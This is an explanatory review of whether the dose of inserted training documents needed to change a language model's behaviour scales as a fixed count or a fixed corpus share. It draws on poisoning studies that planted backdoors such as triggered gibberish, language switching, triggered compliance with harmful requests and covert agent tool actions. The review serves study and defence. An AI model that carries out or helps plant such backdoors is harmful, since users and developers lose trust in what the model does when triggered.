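# Document counts and corpus shares as measures of training-data dose

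## Two ways to state a dose of training data

Developers sometimes add documents of a particular kind to a language model's training data to change its behavior, for instance to make it more honest. Attackers do the same to cause harm, which security researchers call data poisoning. The amount of text added is the dose, and researchers state it as a count (250 documents) or as a share of the training data (0.1% of tokens). The two units are interchangeable for a single model, but they differ when the dose is extrapolated to a model trained on a hundred times as much text. If the same change requires a fixed count, the larger model needs the same number of documents, but if it requires a fixed share, the larger model needs a hundred times as much added text.

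The difference between a fixed count and a fixed share drew attention in 2025. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents could plant a simple triggered behaviour in models whose training data differed more than twentyfold in size. If a fixed count also sufficed for a general tendency such as honesty, shaping the largest models would take very little data. If a general tendency needs a fixed share, the amount of data required grows with the corpus. Much of the relevant evidence comes from security experiments on behaviours quite unlike honesty, so what it shows about general tendencies depends heavily on how well each experiment could separate the effect of count from that of share.

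### Documents, tokens and stages of training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. A document is one continuous item in the training data, such as a web page or an article. Documents vary widely in length. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly published model family whose data include 22.3 million scientific PDFs of more than 8,000 tokens each. These PDFs average almost 29,000 tokens, so an average one contains as much text as 17 of the documents that Souly and colleagues inserted. When lengths differ this much, a count of inserted tokens is a safer measure of dose than a count of documents.

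Olmo 3 also follows the usual order of training. Pretraining comes first and consists of next-token prediction on a large, varied corpus, in this case up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining follows on a smaller mix of 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. Olmo 3 then adds a short stage on long documents, which completes the base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference training on better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining is further next-token training of an existing checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) on new text.

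The boundaries between these stages are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and treats continued pretraining as the limiting case, in which no general data remain in the mix. Midtraining accounts for under 2% of Olmo 3's base-model tokens, while *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives it roughly the last tenth. A share therefore means little without a stated denominator. For example, 100 million inserted tokens would be 0.1% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix but about 0.0017% of its pretraining tokens.

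The behaviours that people try to instil also differ in kind. A backdoor appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A disposition, such as choosing the honest option, shows across many ordinary inputs without any trigger. Clean data, meaning all the training data other than the inserted documents, will hardly ever contain a well-chosen trigger, so they teach the model almost nothing about how to respond to it. But they contain many examples of people telling the truth and of people lying. Some of these are competing documents, meaning clean documents that teach the model a different response in the same contexts as the inserted ones. This is a reason to doubt that dose results for backdoors carry over to dispositions, though only experiments can settle it.

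### Converting one unit into the other

A single identity connects the two units:

**share = count × mean document length ÷ total training tokens**

The inserted documents in the study by Souly and colleagues average 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The smallest model in the study has 600 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a standard corpus of 12 billion tokens, so 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the corpus. The largest model has 13 billion parameters and a corpus of 260 billion tokens, so 250 documents make up 0.00016%. The document count is the same for both models, but the share is smaller for the largest model by a factor of nearly 22. Keeping the share at 0.0035% in the larger corpus would have taken about 5,400 documents.

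Document count and corpus share diverge only when the size of the corpus changes. Within one corpus, total tokens and mean document length are constant, so doubling the count doubles the share. An experimenter who tries ten doses in a corpus of 100 billion tokens can plot the effect against either measure. No statistical analysis of those ten runs will reveal whether the model responded to 100 million tokens or to 0.1% of the corpus.

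Intermediate checkpoints partly get around this, because a half-finished run has in effect trained on a smaller corpus. Souly and colleagues used this idea with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed training with inserted data at rates between 0.1% and 5%, and compared runs when each had trained on the same number of inserted documents. At that point, a run at 0.1% has trained on fifty times as much text since the restart as a run at 5%.

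Before 2025, studies of poisoning during pretraining mostly stated their doses as percentages. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who could control 0.1% of the training tokens. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on the same 100 billion tokens. For one backdoor, they also lowered the dose in tenfold steps to 0.0001% and found that 0.001% still had a clear effect after post-training.

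In that corpus, 0.001% is one million tokens, so either figure describes the result accurately. But they imply different doses in a corpus of another size. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, the percentage implies a dose of 59 million tokens, while the count still implies one million. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either figure, since corpus size never varied. This was easy to miss because results are customarily reported as percentages, which seem to apply to a corpus of any size.

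The custom had a rationale, because a percentage is a natural way to describe an attacker who controls part of the public web. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 2025 study, objects in its own account of the work that training data grow with model size, so a fixed percentage soon implies more inserted text than would probably ever exist. Shares are still common. Tice and colleagues, who measure a disposition, report a dose of about 1% of tokens at one corpus size, and their figure is ambiguous in the same way.

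### What an experiment has to vary

One way to separate the two units is to fix the count and vary the corpus size, as Souly and colleagues did in their main pretraining runs. If the effect holds steady as the corpus grows, the share cannot govern it, because the share falls. If the effect fades, the clean data are diluting the inserted documents, and only tests at larger counts can show how many more documents would restore it. Counts close to the point where the effect fails are the informative ones, because at a count far above the number required for any of the models, the results would look flat even if that number doubled or tripled from the smallest corpus to the largest.

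The reverse approach is to fix the share and let the count grow. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) does this with five models between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, with inserted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens. The corpora therefore range from about 2.6 billion to 52 billion tokens. At the 0.01% setting, the smallest model is trained on about 260,000 inserted tokens and the largest on 5.2 million. If the effect grew with corpus size, that would suggest that a smaller share is enough in larger corpora. A constant effect would be harder to interpret, because it would appear if a fixed share were required, but also if a fixed count were enough and every model had already passed it, with the effect at its maximum.

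Testing several document counts at each of several corpus sizes removes most of these ambiguities. The experimenter can then find the required dose for each corpus size, which is the smallest count that produces a stated change in behaviour. For a backdoor, that change might be an attack success rate of 80%, meaning that the model shows the planted behaviour on 80% of triggered inputs. Souly and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in fine-tuning, where runs take little compute, using 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples and a range of inserted counts at each size.

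In pretraining, each combination of model size, corpus size and document count requires a model trained from scratch. The pretraining experiment had 24 combinations with three random seeds each, for a total of 72 models. The expense pushes experimenters to test only a few widely spaced counts, which can hide a large change in the number of documents required. For example, if the counts increase in tenfold steps and one corpus is a hundred times larger than the other, 100 documents might fail and 1,000 succeed in both. The requirement may then be constant, or it may have risen from just over 100 to nearly 1,000.

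### Model size as a third variable

Researchers rarely enlarge a corpus without also enlarging the model. Scaling experiments usually train each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal amount, often called Chinchilla-optimal. A 13-billion-parameter model then gets 260 billion tokens, and a 600-million-parameter model gets 12 billion. Any difference between the two models may come from the additional clean data or the additional parameters.

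The two influences could well work in opposite directions. More clean data may dilute the inserted documents, while larger models, as Souly and colleagues note from earlier work, can learn from fewer examples. If *N* is the number of training tokens and *P* the number of parameters, the required count might grow as *N* to the power *a* and shrink as *P* to the power *b*. In a series of models where *N* is always 20 times *P*, the experimenter would then observe only the difference, *a* − *b*. A required count that stays flat is equally consistent with neither variable mattering and with both exponents being 0.5 and cancelling out.

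Separating the effects of model size and corpus size requires training runs that depart from the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. Souly and colleagues also trained their 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the compute-optimal amount of data, which gives a fourfold range of corpus size at each of these model sizes. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, which held document count and corpus share constant and isolated the effect of model size. Both designs also change the number of tokens per parameter. Because this ratio is corpus size divided by model size, no experiment can vary one of the three quantities while holding the other two constant.

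A developer who plans to stay at 20 tokens per parameter needs only the combined figure, but many developers go above that ratio. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for example, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, about 170 per parameter. For models like this, the clean data have grown much faster than the parameters, so the developer needs to know *a* by itself.

### The dose exponent

The exponent *a* is a convenient summary of the whole question. With model size held fixed, or with its influence accounted for separately, the dose exponent is the number *a* in

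**required count = *k* × (training tokens)^*a***

where *k* is a constant that depends on the behaviour and on how large a change the experimenter asks for. An exponent of 0 means that a fixed count suffices however large the corpus. An exponent of 1 means that the required count grows in proportion to the corpus, so that a fixed share is needed. Two measurements are enough for an estimate: divide the logarithm of the ratio of required counts by the logarithm of the ratio of corpus sizes.

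The choice between document count and corpus share can matter a lot. Suppose that 1,000 documents are enough to produce an effect in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, and that a developer wants the same effect in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

| Dose exponent | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 3,200 | 5,600 |
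| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 10,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

At exponent 0 the developer can reuse the original thousand documents, but at exponent 1 the developer needs a million, which somebody has to write or generate. People arguing about whether count or share "is what matters" can easily forget the rows between. If document length is constant, the required share changes as *N* to the power *a* − 1. At any exponent between 0 and 1, the required count therefore rises with the corpus while the required share falls, so neither carries over unchanged to a corpus of a different size.

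The true relation need not be a power law. Souly and colleagues fitted equations to their backdoor results and found that the required document count in fine-tuning grew roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. In their Pythia pretraining runs, the count did not depend on dataset size. A double logarithm grows so slowly that, over any realistic range of corpus sizes, it would look like a power law with an exponent close to zero. Souly and colleagues add that other formulas could fit the same points about as well.

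*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) reports a similar-looking exponent that measures something else. The paper compares poisoned and clean models with the same architecture and token budget, and finds that the damage to general language modelling grows roughly as a power of the poison rate. Damage here is the relative rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The exponent describes how quickly this damage grows as the poisoned share rises at a given token budget, and its value implies nothing about how many documents a larger corpus would need.

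## Planting a triggered behaviour with a fixed number of documents

The evidence for a dose exponent near zero comes mainly from Souly and colleagues, who planted only backdoors in 72 pretraining runs and in smaller tests on Pythia and two fine-tuned assistants.

### The pretraining runs

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The two smaller models were also trained on half-size and double-size corpora, which made eight pairings of model and corpus. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a 43-fold difference. Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each corpus at random positions.

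The planted behaviour comes from Zhang and colleagues. The model is meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. This is crude, but an experimenter can test for it in a base model at any checkpoint. Compliance with harmful requests is much harder to study this way, because a model will continue harmful text with or without the trigger until post-training teaches it to refuse.

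The test uses perplexity, which here measures how uncertain the model is about each token it writes. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens, so fluent text scores low and random text scores high. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 openings of ordinary text, once with the trigger appended and once without. They counted the result as a success if average perplexity was more than 50 higher with the trigger, on the ground that text at that level has visibly degraded.

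The exact cut-off made little difference. No model learned the behaviour from 100 documents. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 in every pairing by the end of training, and 500 documents also worked in every pairing. The shares below are calculated from the mean document length of 1,680 tokens.

| Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | Share at 100 documents (failed) | Share at 250 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|
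| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.00070% | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.00084% | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.00021% | 0.00053% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.00030% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.000065% | 0.00016% |

The 600-million-parameter rows alone rule out a fixed share of the corpus above which the model learns the behaviour and below which it doesn't. At that size, 100 documents failed in a corpus of 6 billion tokens, where they made up 0.0028% of the text, but 250 documents worked in a corpus of 24 billion tokens, where they made up 0.0018%. The 2-billion-parameter rows show the same pattern. The gap is wider across model sizes, since the 13-billion-parameter model learned the behaviour at about one-seventeenth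 of the share that failed in the smallest corpus.

### How constant the count is

Ruling out a fixed share of the corpus does not show that the required number of documents is fixed. Souly and colleagues call this number "near-constant", but they tested three widely spaced doses, so it could still vary somewhat.

In every corpus, the required dose lies between 100 and 250 documents. The steepest rise these bounds allow is from just over 100 in the smallest corpus to 250 in the largest, a 2.5-fold increase over a 43-fold range of data. The dose exponent would then be ln 2.5 ÷ ln 43, or about 0.24. This figure is calculated from the published doses, and Souly and colleagues do not report it. The requirement could also fall as the corpus grows, with an exponent as low as −0.24. Even the upper limit of 0.24 is well below 1, and at that exponent a corpus a thousand times larger would need about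 five times as many documents.

Tracking each run during training narrows the range further. A run that ends with 500 inserted documents passes through every smaller count, so the point at which triggered text turns into gibberish shows the number needed more precisely than the final result does. In the charts that Anthropic published with the study, this happens after roughly 150 to 250 documents in the 600-million-parameter models, 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter models, and 100 to 125 in the two largest models. It happens no later in the largest corpora and, if anything, earlier.

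The runs with 250 documents are consistent with this. The smallest of the models trained with compute-optimal data changed last, about three-quarters of the way through training, and finished with the smallest increase, around 240. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models changed a little after the halfway point and reached increases of 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes largely overlap.

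These onset figures are rough readings of noisy curves, but they suggest that 100 documents were only slightly too few to plant the behaviour in the two largest models. Testing a few more doses between 100 and 250 documents would have been more informative than testing 500.

### Larger models learn from fewer examples

Model size also differs between the two ends of the 43-fold range, and studies before the 2025 one found evidence that it affects the required dose. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) inserted 100 examples into the fine-tuning data of models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model's misclassification rate was more than double that of the smallest model. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found that larger models on average learned harmful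 behaviour from inserted fine-tuning data more quickly, though the Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were inserted. They then post-trained each model into an agent that operates a computer. They counted a test prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the planted behaviour. With one kind of trigger, the success rates were 13%, 52% and 93%, from the smallest model to the largest. With another kind, they were 2%, 4% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models retain the association better through post-training, so the trend may partly reflect how well models retain the behaviour and not only how easily they learn it.

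If model size does help, it could be offsetting some dilution in the from-scratch runs. The largest set-up had 43 times as many training tokens as the smallest and about 22 times as many parameters. The ceiling of 0.24 therefore applies to *a* − 0.82*b*, where *b* is again the exponent for model size, and not to *a* alone. If *b* were 0.3, for example, the dose exponent *a* could be as high as 0.49 without contradicting any of the final results. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that such an offset is possible.

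At a single model size, the corpus varies only fourfold, so the final results constrain the exponent weakly. They are compatible with any value up to ln 2.5 ÷ ln 4, or about 0.66.

Intermediate checkpoints also allow comparisons at equal document counts. After seeing 200 inserted documents, a 600-million-parameter model has processed 2.4 billion tokens if its corpus is half-size with 500 such documents in total, and 19.2 billion if its corpus is double-size with 250. The amount of clean data differs eightfold, yet in both cases the behaviour emerges between 150 and 250 documents. If the required count rose from 150 to 250 with that eightfold increase, the exponent relating it to the amount of clean data would be about 0.25. The wider range for the 2-billion-parameter models allows an exponent of about 0.33. In the published charts, the behaviour begins at roughly the same count whatever the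 corpus size, so the true exponent is probably well below these limits.

The Pythia runs cover a wider range of insertion rates at a single model size, 6.9 billion parameters. The planted behaviour was a switch from English to German after the trigger, which keeps the output fluent, unlike the gibberish behaviour. Runs whose insertion rates differed by up to fiftyfold reached similar success rates after the same number of inserted documents. But each run lasted only 300 training steps, compared with 143,000 in Pythia's full pretraining, so the amount of clean text between inserted documents was small by pretraining standards.

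### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

In the fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues used the same model throughout and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the requests included the trigger. They plotted the median of five runs for each setting. The attack success rate depended on the number of inserted examples, and the number of clean examples made little difference. The models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

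How far this result generalises depends on what the clean data contained. Each training set combined harmless instructions, harmful requests followed by refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger followed by compliant answers. Souly and colleagues always included as many refusals as inserted examples, and they enlarged a training set by adding harmless instructions. The hundredfold increase therefore consisted of text unrelated to the triggered behaviour, and in these runs they did not test training sets with more refusals than inserted examples.

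They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The pattern was the same, although this model needed more inserted examples than Llama did. OpenAI does not publish how the service trains its models, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

The figures are more precise for a second behaviour in GPT-3.5-turbo, again a switch from English to German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 inserted examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

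Even if the number required rose from 50 to 90 over that hundredfold range, the exponent would be ln 1.8 ÷ ln 100, or about 0.13. This upper bound is tighter than any from the pretraining runs, and differences in model size do not affect it. However, it comes from fine-tuning on English questions and answers, which Souly and colleagues note are much less diverse than pretraining data. Most of the results at 100,000 examples also rest on a single run.

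### What the fitted equations imply

Souly and colleagues obtained their equations by symbolic regression, in which a program combines basic operations into many candidate formulas and searches for simple ones that fit the data. For language switching in GPT-3.5-turbo, with *n* examples in total and *m* of them inserted, the search produced

**success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^m)**

To find the dose that gives 80% success, set the left side to 0.8 and take logarithms:

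**0.9^m = 0.223 ÷ ln(n/2)**

Each additional inserted example multiplies the left side by 0.9, while the size of the dataset enters only through a logarithm. Solving for *m* requires taking a second logarithm, which is why the required count scales with the double logarithm of the dataset's size. A dataset of 1,000 requires about 32 inserted examples, and a dataset of 100,000 requires about 37.

Both numbers fall below the measured range of 50 to 90. Rounding can explain the mismatch, because the solution is very sensitive to the constant 0.9. A value of 0.94, which also rounds to 0.9, gives 54 and 63. With either constant, the larger dataset needs about 17% more inserted examples, which over a hundredfold range corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.03. The printed equation is therefore a reasonable guide to how the requirement grows but a poor guide to the number of examples needed.

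The equation for Llama has a similar form, 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m). Over the same range, the number of examples it predicts are needed for 80% success rises from 30 to 34. The leading 0.86 limits the predicted success rate to 86%, however many examples an attacker inserts.

The equation for Pythia, 0.0047^(0.37^m), does not include the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues define *m* as a number of inserted samples in all three equations, but by that definition three or four documents would bring the success rate to 80%. The unit is more likely a whole batch, the set of sequences that a model processes in one training step.

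Another Pythia experiment by Souly and colleagues supports this interpretation. They took checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of ordinary pretraining and trained each on batches made up entirely of inserted text. All three models showed the behaviour strongly after four such batches, and the equation gives 90% for *m* = 4. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so 80% success would take about 3,300 inserted sequences. Packing the inserted text so densely may partly explain why that number is so large.

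If the unit is a batch, the absence of *n* from the equation is weaker evidence than it seems. The amount of clean data in that experiment varied only about fourfold. All of it came before the inserted text, so it did not dilute the dose as it would in a mixed corpus.

### A theory that works in shares

The fitted equations describe the results but do not explain why a roughly constant count should be enough. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, studied this question using a model that is simple enough to solve exactly and learns to separate two overlapping clusters of points. An attacker moves a share π of the points in one cluster a distance α in a fixed direction and gives them the label of the other cluster. That displacement is the trigger, and α is its strength. Seddik and Seddik derive the weakest trigger that achieves a given success rate.

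How much stronger the trigger must be to offset a smaller share depends on whether the model learns its own features, the internal quantities from which it computes its output. If the features are fixed in advance, success depends on πα², so a hundredfold cut in the share π requires a tenfold increase in the trigger strength α. If the features adapt to the data, as they do in modern networks, the model develops a detector for the trigger. Success then depends on πα⁴, and the same cut requires a trigger only about three times as strong.

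So feature learning makes backdoors easier to plant, but it does not keep the number of documents needed constant as the corpus grows. For a trigger of constant strength, success in this model depends only on the inserted documents' share of the corpus, which corresponds to a dose exponent of 1. With a fixed count, a corpus 43 times as large would need a trigger about 2.6 times as strong, but Souly and colleagues did not strengthen theirs as the corpus grew. The discrepancy probably arises because the theory describes a model at the exact minimum of its average loss, where only the proportions of the data can matter. A language model in pretraining takes a limited number of steps and never reaches that minimum, so the number of times it is trained on the inserted text can matter separately from the text's share of the corpus.

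### More complex behaviours

Souly and colleagues say they tested only a narrow subset of backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Anthropic adds that the trend may not continue in larger models, and that earlier work had already found some behaviours, such as backdoored code and bypassed safety guardrails, harder to plant than gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also argues that a backdoor that triggers gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy in a frontier model.

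*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) provides a partial test. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to take a triggered action through its software tools, and varied the numbers of inserted and clean examples separately over 161 runs. Success again depended on the number of inserted examples and had no steady relation to their share of the data. But no run succeeded with fewer than 750 inserted examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. That is more than ten times the number that language switching needed in GPT-3.5-turbo, although differences in the models and training methods may explain some of the gap.

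The clean data in these runs varied only fourfold, from 795 examples to 3,181, which is too narrow a range to detect a small exponent. Results near the threshold also varied widely by chance. In one setting, four runs that differed only in random seed ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%, so a required dose estimated from one or two runs could be very inaccurate. The balance between inserted and clean examples did affect whether the behaviour was specific to the trigger. When the inserted examples outnumbered the clean ones, most of the models that had learned the behaviour also showed it without the trigger.

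Hu and colleagues reduced the dose for their 4-billion-parameter agent, using the less effective of their two kinds of trigger. At 0.1% of the corpus, the agent showed the behaviour on 20% of prompts after post-training. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it did so on 1.4%, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. A dose twenty times larger produced a lower rate, 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise, since they trained one model at each dose.

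The agent experiment used 2,500 documents, ten times the number that planted the gibberish behaviour, but the two doses contained similar amounts of text. The agent documents average about 200 tokens, for a total of about 500,000, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues inserted. The effect was strong in the gibberish experiment and very weak in the agent experiment. This may be because the behaviours differ in complexity, or because Hu and colleagues tested their agent after a full course of post-training, while Souly and colleagues tested base models.

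A more complex behaviour could also raise the constant *k* in the dose equation without changing the exponent. The required count would then be larger but still fixed. The agent experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because every run used a corpus of 100 billion tokens.

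## When the rest of the corpus competes with the inserted documents

Souly and colleagues found a near-constant document count for behaviours with a trigger. A disposition, however, has to compete with the clean data, and a short calculation suggests that this could make the required dose a fixed share of the corpus rather than a fixed count.

### Why a trigger may be special

During pretraining, a model's loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Take a single context, and suppose that *n* inserted documents continue it with response A while *M* competing documents continue it with response B. If the model gives A the probability *p* and B the rest, its total loss in this context is

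**loss = −n ln p − M ln(1 − p)**

The loss is lowest where *n*/*p* = *M*/(1 − *p*), which gives

**p = n ÷ (n + M)**

The model therefore does best by matching the frequencies in its data. The right-hand side is the share among competing documents, which is the number of inserted documents divided by the number of inserted plus competing documents. The formula does not include text on other subjects, so adding a million bread recipes to the corpus does not change the best way to continue a question about a lost wallet.

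With a rare trigger, *M* is close to zero, so the best *p* is close to 1 for any *n*. A larger corpus doesn't lower the best *p*, because the added text doesn't contain the trigger either. In an ordinary context, *M* grows with the corpus. A web crawl ten times as large will have roughly ten times as many passages in which someone faces an awkward question and lies. If *n* stays the same and is small compared with *M*, the best *p* falls almost tenfold.

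Taken literally, the formula implies that one document is enough to plant a backdoor, yet 100 documents failed in every pretraining run by Souly and colleagues. The formula describes where training would end if it continued until the loss stopped falling, and a model needs some number of exposures to get near that point. Call this minimum count *n*₀. If *r* is the share among competing documents that a developer wants to reach, solving *n*/(*n* + *M*) = *r* for *n* and adding the minimum gives

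**required dose = max(n₀, rM ÷ (1 − r))**

Suppose a corpus contains 1 million competing documents and the developer wants the model to give the inserted response 10% of the time. The required dose is 0.1 × 1,000,000 ÷ 0.9, or about 111,000 documents. With 10 million competing documents, it is 1.11 million. The table extends this invented case to other targets and uses 250, from the backdoor experiments, as the value of *n*₀.

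| Competing documents | Target 10% | Target 50% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rare trigger) | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 million | 111,000 | 1 million | 9 million |
| 10 million | 1.11 million | 10 million | 90 million |

The dose exponent is 0 as long as *n*₀ is the larger term. For a 10% target, that holds up to 2,250 competing documents, and beyond that the required dose grows in proportion to *M*. Raising the target from 10% to 90% multiplies the required dose by 81.

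Corpus size affects the formula only through *M*, the number of competing documents. Doubling a corpus by adding source code may hardly change the number of competing documents for honesty, in which case the required dose would barely change. If competing documents grow more slowly than the corpus, the dose exponent lies between 0 and 1. Removing competing documents works as well as adding inserted ones. If a filter removes nine-tenths of them, the second term falls tenfold.

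This model still has to be tested. It assumes that training runs to completion, that each context is learned separately, and that the competing documents can be identified. Tests on preferences and dispositions bear on it most directly, but studies of arithmetic and factual knowledge already show where some of its parts hold and where they fail.

### How closely models match frequencies

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested frequency matching by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Because *n* equals *M*, frequency matching predicts that the correct solution gets half the probability.

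In one version, the wrong solutions all followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 43.5% to 48.8% of the probability. The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, which makes a string more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on a larger corpus, and their results were within one percentage point of 50%. He tested these models on problems that were not in their training data, so the frequencies had carried over to new cases, as a disposition would also have to.

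Something similar happened in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so every mention of France became Japan, and mixed the altered and original text in equal amounts. The models rated the true version of a new paragraph as more likely in 46% to 49% of pairs. One consistent false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, was an exception. With that rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6% of the time, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this.

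The departures from frequency matching were larger when each wrong solution contained a random error. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution got 59% of the probability when compared with all the errors that Krestnikov's program could have generated. He then trained models on data with one, two or four random errors for each correct solution. Frequency matching would give the correct solution 50%, 33% and 20% of the probability, but the models gave it 56%, 45% and 36%. In terms of odds, each correct solution counted as much as 1.3, 1.6 and 2.3 wrong ones. With solutions of equal length, the figures are 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8, so part of the apparent rise comes from differences in length.

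This is probably because a model can learn to predict correct answers from the problem, but not random errors. In the larger models, the correct solution got 55% to 57% against unpredictable errors but only 43% to 45% when one visible digit determined which error appeared. The lower figures may partly reflect less confidence in the correct answer, because this measure also counts probability the model gives to errors that aren't in the data.

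For a disposition, this suggests that competing documents may carry less weight if the people in them respond to a situation in many unrelated ways. A consistent set of inserted documents could then have more influence than its size alone would suggest. With the highest of the weights above, the dose in the invented case would fall from 111,000 documents to about 48,000, but the dose exponent would still be 1. The evidence for such a weight is thin. Models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference for correct solutions on the main corpus, although the measure is biased against them.

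Krestnikov's results also show how much the estimated dose can depend on how an experimenter measures behaviour. When correct solutions made up 40% of the data and a consistent false rule made up 60%, the model assigned a higher probability to the false solution in 72% of pairs. When the false rule's share rose to 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. The results of a test that records only which response ranks higher can therefore shift sharply while the underlying probabilities change gradually.

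Dividing the competing documents among several responses distorts such a test further. With one false rule, the smallest model ranked the correct solution above the false one in 47% of pairs, and with two false rules this rose to 79%, yet the correct solution's share of the total probability stayed at 48%. An experimenter who always takes a model's most likely response could see the inserted behaviour take over well before the inserted documents outnumber all the competing documents combined, while one who samples responses at random would see a gradual increase.

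### Facts that clean data do not contradict

The dose formula treats *n*₀ as a constant, so unrelated clean data should make no difference. This can be badly wrong for factual knowledge. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with biographies of invented people, each listing a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. The web text didn't mention these people, so no documents competed with the biographies. The models still failed to learn the biographies when their share of the mix was too small.

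A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens that included biographies of 320,000 people recalled almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25% of the tokens or less. Accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%.

More exposures at the same share did not help. Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model for sixteen times as long, keeping the biographies at a 20% share. It saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy remained near zero. The larger model also failed after about 200 exposures to each biography. If a fixed number of exposures were enough, both models should have learned the facts.

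If a model needs a fixed number of exposures to learn the biographies, halving their share of the corpus should double the training time required. This roughly held in the 70-million-parameter model as long as the biographies made up more than 40% of tokens. Below that share, the required time rose much faster than a fixed count would predict. At 25%, it was more than 2.9 times what Gu and colleagues had predicted by fitting a power law to the higher shares.

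They explain the threshold by the limited amount of information that a model can store. To reduce its average loss as far as possible, a model should use its capacity where each additional bit reduces the loss most. A bit used on a fact helps every time the fact comes up, so its value depends on how frequent the fact is in the whole mix. A bit used on web text becomes less valuable as the model grows, because a larger model has already captured the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text falls with the number of parameters *P* as *P* to the power −α, then a fact is worth storing only above

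**threshold frequency ∝ P^−(α + 1)**

Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. They measured an exponent of 1.152 for the biography threshold across models of different sizes. In three families of published models, larger models also reliably answered questions about less popular Wikipedia topics. The minimum popularity fell roughly as a power of model size, though the slopes differed.

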